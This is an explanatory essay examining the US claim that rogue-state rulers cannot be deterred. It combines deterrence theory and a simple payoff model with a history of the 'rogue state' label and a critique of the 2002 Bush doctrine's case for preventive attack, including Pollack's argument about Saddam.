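# The claim that rogue-state leaders cannot be deterred, and what the record shows

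## What deterrence requires and what "undeterrable" can mean

Since the 1990s, US officials have argued that the rulers of "rogue states" might use weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, or WMD), or give them to terrorists, even if they faced devastating retaliation. "Rogue state" is a policy label for hostile states that these officials accused of seeking WMD, sponsoring terrorism and flouting international rules. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration made the claim about their rulers one of its main reasons for being ready to use force first.

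The case for striking a rogue state first depends on whether its leader can be deterred. If no threat will stop him, waiting is more dangerous than striking, because each year gives him more time to build the weapon and use it. But a first strike starts an unnecessary war if a threat would have stopped him.

### Threats and the promises that go with them

Deterrence means stopping an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it would gain. *Grand Strategy* (2025), an explainer from the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, divides deterrence into two main types, as does most of the literature. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that would make the attacker regret even a successful attack. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, for instance through missile defences or protective suits for troops.

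*Legacies Worth Considering* (Zilincik 2026) traces the confusion around "denial" to two separate traditions, coercion and control. Denial counts as deterrence only when it convinces an enemy that his attack would fail, which is coercion and leaves the decision with him. Making the attack physically impossible is control, which does not depend on what he believes.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from what he named compellence, which means using threats to make an adversary do something or undo what it has already done. A state can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, preferably forever, but to compel, it has to move first, set a deadline and specify how much it wants, because "Go back" invites the question "How far?" The target also has to give way visibly. Compellence is therefore harder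 than deterrence. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and put compellence's success rate at about 35 percent.

Washington has made both deterrent and compellent demands on rogue states, often at the same time. It has told them not to use their chemical weapons, which is a deterrent demand, and to dismantle their nuclear programmes, which is a compellent one. A ruler who refuses for years to dismantle a nuclear programme has not shown that he would ignore a threat meant to stop him from using the weapons it produces.

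Both deterrent and compellent threats need an assurance that a state which complies will not be attacked anyway. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a choice only if he also believes that stopping will save him. In deterrence this promise is usually implicit, and each day without an attack confirms it. The promise is harder to believe in compellence, because a state that gives up territory has little way of knowing that its enemy won't come back for more. Biddle states that a target will not concede if it will suffer either way.

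### Preemption and preventive attack

A government that has given up on threats can strike first, and whether that strike is called preemptive or preventive has legal consequences. A preemptive strike is made against an attack believed to be imminent, while a preventive strike aims to stop a danger that may arise later. Litwak (2002) complained in *The New Calculus of Pre-emption* that American debate used "pre-emption" for both. The Bush administration also used the word for both in its 2002 National Security Strategy, while arguing for a looser definition of imminence.

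Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves a state's right of self-defence. As Litwak describes the prevailing reading, governments accept self-defence before an attack only when the threat is "instant, overwhelming and leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Suspicious activity at a weapons plant does not meet that test. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the UN Security Council rejected the claim and condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council can authorise force against a threat to peace even when war is not imminent, but any of its five permanent members can veto that. A preventive attack without the Council's approval therefore has a very weak legal basis.

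*Preemptive Action*, a July 2003 paper by Bunn for the US National Defense University, cites the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that a "sufficient threat" could justify striking first even if an attack was not imminent. By this phrase, which he admitted was vague, Walzer meant a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that turns the intent into a positive danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk.

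Bunn also noticed that as an enemy gets closer to using a weapon, a first strike becomes easier to justify but less likely to work, because by then the enemy has probably buried, dispersed or hidden the targets, or given his commanders authority to fire without him. This helps to explain why governments that think about striking first nearly always think about it early, when a strike is more likely to destroy the weapons but much less likely to persuade anyone that it was necessary. Litwak examined five episodes in which states considered or used force against WMD programmes, from American planning against China in 1963 to the 1998 missile strike on a factory in Sudan. Apart from one moment in the 1991 Gulf War, he found no case in which the use of WMD was imminent.

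### When a leader attacks

A small piece of arithmetic shows what a threat has to achieve. Let G be what a leader gains from an attack that goes unpunished, L what he loses if punishment comes, p the chance that it comes, and R the value to him of holding back. He attacks when

(1 − p)G − pL > R

All four quantities are the leader's own estimates, not his enemy's. Rearranging the condition shows that the threat works when p, the chance of punishment, exceeds (G − R) / (G + L). The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios among G, R and L matter.

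| Leader | G | L | R | Threat works if p is above | At p = 50%, attacking is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears the punishment, content with the present | 10 | 100 | 0 | about 9% | worse than waiting by 45 |
| Feels little of the punishment | 10 | 20 | 0 | about 33% | worse than waiting by 5 |
| Thinks he may well lose power anyway | 10 | 100 | −50 | about 55% | better than waiting by 5 |

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, so Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) treats threats as inherently implausible. Deterrence can work between nuclear powers only because a small chance of retaliation can be enough. A leader who would lose ten times as much as they could gain is deterred if they believe the chance is above about 9%.

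The last column matters as much as the thresholds. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND Corporation analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked out a fuller version of this comparison for a Soviet decision to launch a nuclear attack. He took the size of the gap between waiting and striking as an index of how reliable deterrence is. American estimates of Soviet calculations might be wrong, the payoffs might shift, Soviet behaviour might be impulsive, or a subordinate might act without orders. Deterrence can withstand a good deal of this when the gap is 45, but when it is 5, a small error or change could be enough to undo it.

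Threats of punishment raise L and p, denial shrinks G, and assurance raises R. These policy tools are poor substitutes for one another. If better defences halve the gain from 10 to 5, the chance of retaliation needed to deter the leader who feels little of the punishment drops from 33% to 20%. For the leader who thinks he may lose power anyway, it drops only from 55% to 52%, because he would be attacking mainly to avoid losing power.

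### Six meanings of "undeterrable"

In April 1996 the US defence secretary, William Perry, warned that a rogue state "that may be impossible to deter" could get missiles able to reach the United States. The phrase doesn't specify which acts the state could not be deterred from, or why. A ruler is undeterrable with respect to a particular act if no credible threat would stop him from doing it. People who use the word may mean any of six kinds of ruler.

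One of them wants destruction, so he counts retaliation as a benefit and L is negative for him. If he values retaliation at 5, attacking is worth between 5 and 10 to him at every possible p, and making punishment more certain or more severe does not deter him. Denial also fails, because even a failed attack may bring the retaliation he wants. Since no threat works, the only option left is to take away his means of attack. The argument for preventive attack holds without qualification only if the ruler is of this kind.

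Bunn reports that many analysts consider terrorist groups essentially undeterrable because they have no population or territory to protect and their operatives may accept death for the cause. But their cause can still fail, so some analysts expect that denying terrorists their objectives would have a modest deterrent effect over the long run.

A ruler who cares little for his population might lose only 20 if his cities were flattened, where another leader would lose 100. The remedy is to threaten something he does value. For most such rulers that is probably regime survival, meaning the ruling group's hold on power and its members' lives. Biddle quotes Schelling's rule that a coercer needs to know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him", which makes this largely a problem for intelligence services. Once they know what he values, the loss L may be as high for a tyrant as for any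 other leader.

A ruler may also like risk. A risk-acceptant person prefers a gamble to a certain outcome of the same expected value. Suppose a leader stands to gain 10 if he attacks unpunished and lose 100 if he faces retaliation, but he is so drawn to the chance of winning that the loss weighs on him like a loss of only 40. The chance of retaliation needed to deter him rises from 9% to 20%. If the actual chance is 15%, he attacks where a more cautious leader would hold back. He can still be deterred, but only by worse odds. Making retaliation close to certain removes the gamble, and denial makes the prize less worth gambling for. Making an unlikely punishment more destructive is the least promising way to deter him.

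Misjudging p is a more ordinary failing. The real chance of retaliation may be 50%, but a leader who puts it at 5% sees an attack worth 4.5 and goes ahead. He can be rational and still be wrong. Litwak insisted on this distinction between irrationality and a tendency to miscalculate, and concluded that outside powers should state clearly in advance what they will do. Tom Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), a review of research on criminal sanctions, found that the perceived certainty of punishment is the strongest influence on whether people break rules. Unlike burglars and motorists, heads of state face such decisions rarely and have armies at their disposal, so the finding is suggestive at best. It does fit the inequality, where raising p makes the loss more likely and the unpunished gain less likely.

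A ruler who expects to stay anonymous, because he passes a weapon to a terrorist group or attacks in a way that leaves no signature, may estimate p correctly. This was one of Bush's fears in 2002. Here p is the chance that the victim identifies the source multiplied by the chance that it then retaliates. If retaliation against an identified culprit is 90% likely and L is 100, a 10% chance of exposure is enough to deter him. If L is 20, it takes a chance of about 37%. The remedy is better tracing of materials and a believable warning to anyone who might supply them. It is weaker when there are several plausible suspects, because the victim may hesitate to destroy any of them and each suspect can count on that.

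The last ruler has nothing left to lose, or thinks so. Ellsberg's version of the arithmetic is most useful here because it treats waiting as a gamble between continued peace and being struck first. If peace is worth 0 and violent overthrow −100, a leader who thinks overthrow is as likely as not values waiting at −50, as in the bottom row of the table. If he puts the chance of retaliation at 50%, attacking is worth −45 to him, so he attacks once he believes the chance of being overthrown anyway is above 45%. Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". If the leader becomes certain of overthrow, no threat of punishment can deter him, however credible.

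In that extreme case he behaves like the man who wants destruction, but he would accept peace if he believed it was on offer. He lacks assurance, and further threats can make him more likely to attack. Ellsberg's example was a plan to station vulnerable American missiles in Europe. The missiles would have slightly increased the punishment for a Soviet attack, but because they would have been most useful in an American first strike, they would also have given Moscow a stronger reason to strike first. Schelling made the same point about threats in general, arguing that an enemy who believes the attack is coming regardless has more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner.

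A declared policy of preventive attack gives certain rulers reason to think that holding back may not save them. In 2002, Litwak noted a concern that states that felt threatened by the new American doctrine, including Iran and Pakistan, might act first to "pre-empt the pre-emptor".

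## How "rogue state" became a category of US policy

The US government kept a list of hostile states for years before officials began calling them rogues. A 1979 export law required the State Department to name governments that repeatedly supported international terrorism. That December, the department issued its first list, which consisted of Libya, Iraq, South Yemen and Syria. Listed states faced limits on American aid and on exports with military uses. On paper, a government was listed for its conduct and could be removed if that conduct stopped, but politics influenced the list from early on. Washington removed Iraq in 1982, when it wanted to help Saddam Hussein in his war against Iran, and put Iraq back in 1990 after he invaded Kuwait.

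### From terrorism to weapons

In a speech to the American Bar Association in July 1985, just after a hostage crisis in Beirut, President Reagan accused Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Nicaragua of waging a terrorist campaign against the United States and called them "outlaw states" (Reagan 1985). He named only one of the four governments on the original terrorism list, Libya.

Reagan credited the five governments with a shared and fairly coherent strategy, which was to make involvement abroad so painful that the United States would go home. He also warned them that earlier tyrants had mistaken American patience for weakness and had suffered for it. That is a deterrent threat, and it makes sense only if the people hearing it can weigh the consequences. In effect, Reagan was complaining that they had underestimated the chance of punishment. The speech's best-remembered line, about "misfits,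 loony tunes, and squalid criminals", sounds like a diagnosis of madness, but the rest of the speech doesn't support one.

The historian Matthew Frakes traces the change in vocabulary from "outlaw states" to "renegade regimes" to "rogue states" in *Rogue States*, a 2023 dissertation that he later turned into a book. In his account, officials gradually merged state-sponsored terrorism, unpredictable regional aggression and the spread of WMD into a single kind of enemy. Libya, Panama and Iraq were the first examples, and the 1991 Gulf War firmly established the idea. Litwak also treats Iraq as the prototype, because Saddam combined an expansionist foreign policy with a weapons programme. After the war, UN inspectors found that he had spent some $10 billion on its nuclear part.

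The Soviet Union collapsed later that year, and the Pentagon needed a new basis for deciding how large its forces should be. According to American Foreign Relations' *Post–cold War Policy*, an encyclopedia article, the first Bush administration adopted a plan in 1991 to fight and win two regional wars at once against "renegade" nations. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that year that he was running out of villains and was "down to Castro and Kim Il Sung". Michael Klare, a scholar of defence policy, argued in his 1995 book *Rogue States and Nuclear Outlaws* that the Pentagon had cast a few middling Third World powers as a major threat to protect a military budget of nearly Cold War size. He is probably right that the Pentagon needed an enemy to justify the budget, but that doesn't mean it invented one, since Iraq had overrun Kuwait and hidden a nuclear weapons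 programme.

Bill Clinton's first defence secretary, Les Aspin, treated weapons of mass destruction as the central problem. In December 1993 he launched the Defense Counterproliferation Initiative to prepare US forces for nuclear devices held by "rogue states or even terrorists". Its declared aims still included deterring these states from acquiring or using such weapons, along with protecting troops if deterrence failed.

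Lake (1994), *Confronting Backlash States*, gave a fuller definition in *Foreign Affairs*. Anthony Lake was Clinton's national security adviser, and he applied the term "backlash states" to Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya. As American Foreign Relations summarises the article, he described them as often aggressive and defiant, with growing ties to one another. He said that coercive cliques ruled them, suppressed human rights and promoted radical ideologies, that a siege mentality had led them to seek WMD and missiles, and that they "exhibited a chronic inability to engage constructively with the outside world".

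An observer could check most of that list. But the "chronic inability" is a claim about what these governments are capable of, not just what they had done, and it supplies a reason not to negotiate. Still, Lake proposed to contain these regimes and eventually transform them. For Iran and Iraq, this meant containing both at once, where earlier administrations had tried to balance one against the other. Containment relies partly on deterrence, so Lake's policy rested on the assumption that threats could still work on these governments.

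### Missile defence and the doubt about deterrence

Doubt that rogue states could be deterred spread with the argument over missile defence. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles, on the theory that both were safer if neither could escape retaliation. After the Cold War, supporters of such a defence had to explain why the United States, with thousands of nuclear warheads, needed protection from a state with perhaps a handful of missiles. If the threat of retaliation would deter North Korea as it had deterred the Soviet Union, the case for an expensive defence system was much weaker.

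In 1996, Perry warned that a rogue state with missiles that could reach the United States might be impossible to deter. Knopf (2008) recalls in *Wrestling with Deterrence* that advocates of missile defence in the 1990s stressed the "potential undeterrability" of rogue states, especially those under volatile dictators such as Saddam Hussein or Kim Jong Il.

Congress then set up the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who would return to the job in 2001. In its *Executive Summary*, published in July 1998, all nine members agreed that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. The US government might not know about such a decision for several of those years.

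Six weeks after the commission's report, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket. It failed to put its small satellite into orbit, but the launch came at a very good time politically for the commission. In *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, Thielmann (2003) blames the report and the launch together for the political pressure that eventually ended the ABM Treaty.

Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, also checked the forecast on its fifth anniversary. None of the emerging missile states had flight-tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one, and he called the report "spectacularly wrong". The commission, however, had counted its five years from a decision to build. Thielmann grants that it may have misjudged how fast these states could work, whether they had decided to build missiles, or both. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in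 July 2017, nineteen years after the report.

The commission's summary is an odd source for the idea that rogue rulers cannot be deterred. Congress had not asked for advice on policy, and the commissioners' account of motives suggests that such rulers can be deterred. They wrote that countries with regional ambitions wanted to limit American power to intervene near them, and saw ballistic missiles as "highly effective deterrent weapons" and as a means of coercion. A ruler who builds a missile to deter Washington expects another government to consider the consequences of its actions, so he can presumably consider the consequences of his own.

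Advocates made two arguments for a missile shield. The first was that a rogue ruler might attack an American city whatever the punishment. The second was that he might use the threat of such an attack to keep American forces out of a war with his neighbour. Advocates didn't have to choose between these arguments, because a working shield would help in both cases. But only the first depends on the ruler being impossible to deter, and the second is strongest if he is shrewd.

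### Renamed, revived and renamed again

On 19 June 2000 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, told a radio interviewer that the government now said "states of concern" instead of "rogue states". Her spokesman, Richard Boucher, explained the change to reporters in the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (2000). He said a single description had been easy when all these states opposed the Middle East peace process and any form of liberalisation. But he said the category had "outlived its usefulness" because Iran had become more democratic, Libya had partly met UN demands on terrorism, and North Korea had suspended its missile tests. Simeone (2000) reported that Washington had lifted some sanctions on North Korea the same day.

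Boucher insisted that only the description had changed. When a reporter asked whether the same seven countries, "or however many", were now states of concern, he said yes, though he had refused to give a number himself. Asked about Pakistan, he said he wasn't trying to create new categories. Another reporter noted that the administration had used rogue states to justify missile defence, and asked whether the case for it would now change. "Absolutely not," Boucher said. Some countries developing missiles seemed to him to be outside the "traditional strategic stability" between the United States and Russia. He attributed that stability to a network of treaties rather than to anyone's temperament, but this was still a doubt about deterrence, and the administration continued to hold it after dropping the term "rogue state".

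The term returned within eight months, when George W. Bush used his first speech to Congress, in February 2001, to warn of "rogue states intent on developing weapons of mass destruction". His administration later cited these states as a major reason for leaving the ABM Treaty. Knopf finds that the administration already planned to rely less on deterrence before the attacks of September 2001. After the attacks, it preferred preventive action to missile defence as the substitute. Officials who had argued for missile defence by claiming that rogue rulers might be undeterrable now used that claim to argue for striking first.

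Three months after the attacks, Bush called rogue states the most likely source of WMD for terrorists. In his State of the Union address on 29 January 2002, he named Iraq, Iran and North Korea as an "axis of evil" and promised not to let the world's most dangerous regimes threaten Americans with the world's most destructive weapons. "Axis" recalled the wartime alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan, although Iraq and Iran had spent most of the 1980s at war with each other. Supporters of the phrase thought blunt language would make the three governments behave better. Litwak reports that the controversy quickly led the administration to say it was not about to attack any of them. Powell, now secretary of state, said Washington was open to dialogue with Iran and would honour its 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea. That September, the new National Security Strategy formally defined rogue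 states by five attributes.

Barack Obama preferred the term "outliers" to "rogue states", and used it for Iran and North Korea in April 2010. His administration's nuclear policy review that month promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a promise that excluded both countries. An outlier can return to following the rule it broke, so the term leaves more room than "rogue state" for either side to change policy.

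Donald Trump's first National Security Strategy, in 2017, referred again to "the rogue states of Iran and North Korea". In January 2025 he ordered work on a national missile shield against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", complaining that earlier policy had tried only to stay ahead of rogue states. The broader strategies of his second term use the category less. The National Security Strategy of late 2025 describes Iran as the Middle East's chief destabilising force and does not mention North Korea, while the National Defense Strategy of January 2026 discusses the two countries separately.

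### The dispute over the category

The official lists overlap less than a single label suggests.

| State | Terrorism list, 1979 | Reagan, 1985 | Lake, 1994 | Rumsfeld's newer missile threats, 1998 | "Axis of evil", 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| North Korea | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Iraq | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Libya | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
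| Cuba | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| Syria | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Nicaragua | – | yes | – | – | – |
| South Yemen | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Pakistan | – | – | – | – | – |

Syria had WMD and stayed on the terrorism list throughout these years, but Washington hoped it would help with Arab–Israeli peace. Pakistan was an old Cold War partner. Cuba had no WMD, and American Foreign Relations attributes its place among the rogues solely to the political influence of Cuban Americans. It was also unclear which states counted as rogues. The reporter in 2000 referred to seven countries, the same number as on the terrorism list at the time. That list included Syria, but Litwak gives Syria as his example of a state the rogue label left out. At a Heritage Foundation event with three of Rumsfeld's commissioners, *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat*, the host cited nuclear tests by India and Pakistan,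 neither of which was officially a rogue, as evidence that the danger was real.

Litwak, who had worked on non-proliferation at the National Security Council, objected mainly to the term's effect on policy. It has no standing in international law, and its use had pushed the Clinton administration towards one strategy, containment and isolation, for a very mixed group of countries. The administration then needed to make exceptions. By 1994 North Korea's nuclear programme was so advanced that Washington had to negotiate, and in 1997 Iranians elected a reformist president, Mohammad Khatami, whom American diplomacy might have helped slightly. Hard-liners in Congress attacked any such exception as appeasement, an easy charge to make when the government itself had called the other side a rogue. Litwak thinks these problems led the State Department to drop the term in 2000. He would start instead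 from each state's "strategic personality", the history and culture that shape how its leaders see the world and make decisions.

Other scholars have asked who gets to apply the label. In *Setting Boundaries* (2006), Elizabeth Saunders asks whether international society can exclude rogue states. A state can be an outcast only from a community with agreed rules, and governments disagree about what the rules are. In *Perceiving Rogue States* (2007), K. P. O'Reilly studies how American foreign policy elites used the concept, treating it as their perception and not simply as a fact about the countries.

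Defenders of the label reply that it described observable behaviour. According to American Foreign Relations, a rogue in theory had to pursue WMD, support terrorism, severely abuse its own citizens and stridently criticise the United States. Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya did all of this for at least part of the period after the Cold War. Criticising the United States is hardly an offence, but the other three criteria are serious, and they are a fair answer to the charge that Washington made the category up. The treatment of Cuba and Syria shows that officials applied the test badly, not that they had none. Whether labelled states start more conflicts than others is a separate, statistical question.

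The defenders' reply is weaker against the complaint that officials went from judging conduct to judging character. Litwak noted a tension in American policy between describing rogues as "essentially crazy states beyond the pale" and bargaining with North Korea. Bargaining makes sense only with someone who responds to incentives. A ruler who ignores threats and one who watches them closely could both behave in the ways the defenders list, so the claim that rogue leaders cannot be deterred needs separate evidence.

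## The case that rogue leaders cannot be trusted to be deterred

On 1 June 2002, President Bush told graduating cadets at West Point that Americans had to be ready to strike first. The Washington Examiner's *Bush's Big Speech* reports that he spent a month and a half on the text, so he probably chose the words with care. He pointed out that the September 11 attacks had cost less than a single tank, and that an enemy no longer needed a great army to do the United States great harm.

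In his *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy in West Point* (2002), transcribed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, Bush made different claims about terrorists and dictators. He said deterrence "means nothing" against terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend. He said containment of dictators was impossible because "unbalanced dictators" with WMD could fire them on missiles or secretly give them to terrorists. He also allowed that the old strategies still applied "in some cases". He never said outright that threats could not deter a dictator, but left the audience to infer it from the word "unbalanced".

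### The argument of chapter V

In September the White House turned the speech into doctrine in the fifth chapter of its National Security Strategy, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*. The chapter starts with the Soviet Union, which it describes as a "generally status quo, risk-averse adversary", "especially following the Cuban missile crisis", and says that deterrence worked against it. The qualification about the crisis makes the contrast with rogue rulers easier to draw, because it compares them with Soviet leaders who had already had one very bad scare and leaves out most of Khrushchev's time in power.

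The White House then listed five attributes of rogue states:

- They brutalise their own people and squander national resources for their rulers' gain.
- They disregard international law, threaten their neighbours and violate treaties they have signed.
- They are determined to acquire WMD, to use as threats or offensively for their "aggressive designs".
- They sponsor terrorism around the world.
- They reject basic human values and hate the United States.

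The third attribute assumes an answer to a large part of the dispute, which is whether a government wants nuclear weapons for attack or for protection. Jeffrey Record, a former Senate defence staffer and a critic of the doctrine, suspected that the administration had modelled the list on Iraq. In *The Bush Doctrine and War with Iraq* (Record 2003), he noted that Iran sponsored far more terrorism than Iraq did and that North Korea had a far more advanced nuclear programme.

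The White House also claimed that rogue states saw WMD as "weapons of choice", useful for bullying neighbours and offsetting American superiority in conventional forces. The Cold War powers, it wrote, had regarded them as a last resort because using them risked the user's own destruction.

The White House then claimed that retaliation was "less likely to work" against rulers "more willing to take risks, gambling with the lives of their people". This describes both a taste for risk and indifference to the population. An indifferent ruler still responds to threats against what he does value. The first attribute on the White House's list, plundering the country for personal gain, suggests what that might be, since such a ruler has palaces, bank accounts and a position to lose.

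The last step concerned the legal requirement that an attack be imminent. Lawyers had usually taken that to mean visible preparations by armies, navies or air forces. The White House argued that rogue states and terrorists would not attack that way, because they knew they would lose. They would use weapons that they could hide, deliver covertly and fire without warning, so a government that waited for visible preparations might never see any. The United States would therefore act "even if uncertainty remains" about the time and place of the attack, though the White House admitted no uncertainty about whether the enemy would attack.

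An army massing on a border is evidence of what its government intends. Where such evidence was missing, the White House proposed to infer intentions from the kind of regime it was dealing with, which made the character of rogue rulers important to the case for striking first. In *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* (Steinberg, O'Hanlon and Rice 2002), three scholars at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, accepted this approach for known terrorist groups, whose past attacks and explicit statements show what they intend. They found the need for it much less clear with rogue states.

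The White House promised that it would not always use force and told other nations not to treat preemption as a pretext for aggression. But it gave no test for deciding when a threat was serious enough to justify force. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, came closer to giving one in a New York lecture on 1 October. According to Steinberg and colleagues, she said that other remedies should come first and that the risks of waiting must "far outweigh" the risks of action.

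### "Less likely to work" and "inability to deter"

Two sentences before listing its reasons for acting early, the White House went further than "less likely" and cited the "inability to deter a potential attacker" as one reason the country could no longer rely solely on reacting to attacks. If deterrence is merely less likely to work, a government still has to estimate how much less likely and weigh that against the consequences of a war, a comparison it can skip if deterrence is impossible.

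The phrase "a potential attacker" covers both rogue states and terrorists, whom the White House had discussed together in the sentence before. A claim that is plausible about a suicide bomber therefore appears to apply to a president with a palace guard. At that lecture, the White House's *Dr. Condoleezza Rice Discusses President's National Security Strategy* (2002), Rice said that Bush had wanted the document in plain English so that "the boys in Lubbock" could read it. That may explain some of the imprecision, although plain English also allows qualified wording such as "less likely".

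Knopf takes the weaker wording as the administration's real position, since the White House aimed its doubts at "traditional" deterrence and did not rule out other kinds. (His quotation of the passage omits the word "solely", which would have helped his case.) He also counted 22 official strategy documents on terrorism, rogue states and related dangers up to March 2008, and all but one named deterrence as part of American strategy. The administration even tried to deter Iraq. Record notes that it reportedly warned Saddam Hussein that he and his country faced "annihilation" if he used his weapons. The warning would have been pointless if Saddam were impossible to deter, though a government might issue one with little hope that it would work, since a threat has no downside unless it has to be carried out.

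The White House also wrote that rogue states might use WMD to blackmail the United States and its allies and "prevent us from deterring or repelling" aggression. Its companion strategy on WMD, issued in December 2002 and quoted in Record's *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation*, more directly described the weapons as a way "to deter us from responding to aggression against our friends and allies". The Rumsfeld commission had seen the same deterrent motive in 1998. If a ruler needs a bomb to stop Washington from deterring him, Washington is presumably deterring him now.

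John Bolton, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, had already described this kind of ruler a month before the September attacks. In the Washington File's *Under Secretary John Bolton on U.S. Arms Control Policy* (2001), he called "automatic reliance" on deterrence misplaced. But he accepted that rogue states might well know that a nuclear attack on the United States would risk their obliteration. He worried that they would use the prospect of a launch for blackmail. After the attacks, Bolton said that some people were "not going to be deterred by anything", but Knopf's account makes clear that he meant people willing to fly aeroplanes into buildings.

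Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, was speaking of Saddam Hussein when he said, as Record quotes him, that the drive to possess these weapons "brings about the inevitability that they will be used against us or our interests". Armitage moves from possession to use without considering what the owner would expect to happen after using them. In a January 2003 speech transcribed by CNN (2003), he refused to rely on "blind faith" that Saddam would do the right thing, "because he never has". But deterrence is meant for people who would do the wrong thing if they could get away with it, so it doesn't require faith in their good conduct.

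Rice had said much the same before she took office. In a *Foreign Affairs* article in early 2000, quoted by Steinberg and colleagues, she wrote that rogue regimes were "living on borrowed time" and gave no cause for panic. If they acquired WMD, she argued, the weapons would be unusable, because any attempt to use them would bring "national obliteration". By September 2002, a year after the September 11 attacks, she was telling CNN that "we don't want the smoking gun to become a mushroom cloud". The attacks had given Americans strong evidence about terrorists, but much less about how a ruler such as Saddam would respond to a threat.

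### Weapons in the hands of terrorists

The administration's supporters connected rogue states with terrorists because they feared that such a state might arm a terrorist group. A group willing to lose its members may have no laboratory or reactor. A state may have both, but it also has a capital city that the United States can destroy. If the state supplies the weapon and the group delivers it, the attackers have nothing to retaliate against, and the state may escape blame.

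Dick Cheney told a veterans' group on 26 August 2002 that containment was "not possible" once dictators had WMD and were "prepared to share them with terrorists" (White House, *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention*, 2002). In his January 2003 State of the Union address, Bush warned that outlaw regimes could "give or sell" the weapons to terrorists who would use them "without the least hesitation".

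Cheney gave his best defence of the argument two weeks after the veterans' speech, on NBC News' *Meet the Press* (2002). When he suggested that Saddam might use smallpox or anthrax against the United States, the host, Tim Russert, asked whether America would not then "wipe him off the face of the Earth". Cheney replied, "Who did the anthrax attack last fall, Tim?" He was referring to the letters that had killed five Americans in 2001, whose sender was still unknown, and he said he wasn't accusing Iraq. His point was that victims might at first mistake a biological attack for a natural outbreak, and that even after recognising it as an attack they might not learn whom to punish.

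This is a serious answer to Russert, because it holds even if the attacker is sane and fears retaliation. In the arithmetic above, such a ruler attacks because he thinks the chance of exposure is low. The FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect in the anthrax case, and he was an American government scientist. The delay supports Cheney's point about tracing, but the suspect's identity is also a reason to be wary of pressure to blame a known enemy before the attacker is identified.

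Korb (2003), in *A New National Security Strategy in an Age of Terrorists, Tyrants*, set out the best case for each of three rival strategies, written as a memo to the president. In the case for preventive action, he spelled out only one reason to think that enemies would be tempted to use WMD, which was that an attacker would be difficult to identify and punish. He listed the vice president, the defence secretary and his deputy, and hawks in both parties among that strategy's supporters.

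Cheney's example shows that a supplier might escape detection, but not that a ruler would want to give away his most valuable weapons or trust the recipients with them. To argue that Saddam would, the administration mostly pointed to what he and al-Qaeda had in common, chiefly hatred of the United States.

### Pollack's "unintentionally suicidal" ruler

The strongest argument came from Kenneth Pollack, who was outside the administration. He had analysed the Middle East for the CIA and directed Persian Gulf affairs at Clinton's National Security Council. Smyth's *Are the US terrified of nuclear exchanges with Iraq?* describes him as one of the main architects of the containment of Iraq, a policy he had come to think was failing. His book *The Threatening Storm* (2002), published in the same month as the National Security Strategy, called for an invasion to remove Saddam before he could acquire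 nuclear weapons.

In *Why Iraq Can't Be Deterred* (Pollack 2002), an article from the same month, Pollack argued that Saddam, even if he was not mad, was often "unintentionally suicidal", because he misjudged his chances and ignored the likelihood of disaster. Pollack was answering the usual case for deterrence, which was that Saddam was not deliberately suicidal and so would not risk an American nuclear response.

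Pollack blamed this on Saddam's ignorance of the outside world and on the fear that led people around him to tell him what he wanted to hear. Yevgeny Primakov, a Soviet envoy who went to Baghdad in 1991 to urge Saddam to leave Kuwait, later wrote that Saddam gave priority to positive reports and that the bearer of bad news "could pay a high price". In *A Last Chance to Stop Iraq* (Pollack 2003), Pollack counted at least five foreign adventures that he thought had nearly destroyed Saddam, from an attack on Iraq's Kurds in 1974 to a threatened attack on Kuwait in 1994.

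This ruler also misjudges p, the chance of punishment, but his error is much harder to correct. The usual remedy is to state the threat clearly, but in Pollack's account clear statements don't get through. In the earlier example, the ruler holds back only if he puts the chance of punishment above about 9%, and he believes it is 5% when it is really 50%. Suppose Washington then moves troops and issues warnings until the real chance is 90%. If frightened advisers let his estimate rise only to 7%, he still attacks.

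A nuclear weapon would make this worse. Pollack cited defectors and intelligence sources who reported that Saddam expected a bomb to deter the United States, leaving him free to invade or blackmail his neighbours. Saddam's estimate of p would then fall further just when a mistake could do the most harm. Pollack concluded that the choice was "war now or war later", and that the later war would be nuclear.

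Some opponents of the doctrine accepted parts of this argument. Record wrote that if there was a case that Saddam could not be deterred, it rested on his "demonstrated capacity for catastrophic miscalculation". Steinberg and colleagues thought that threats could probably still deter him from the worst acts, but agreed that he would feel less constrained if he had nuclear weapons, and that this was the best reason to keep him from getting them.

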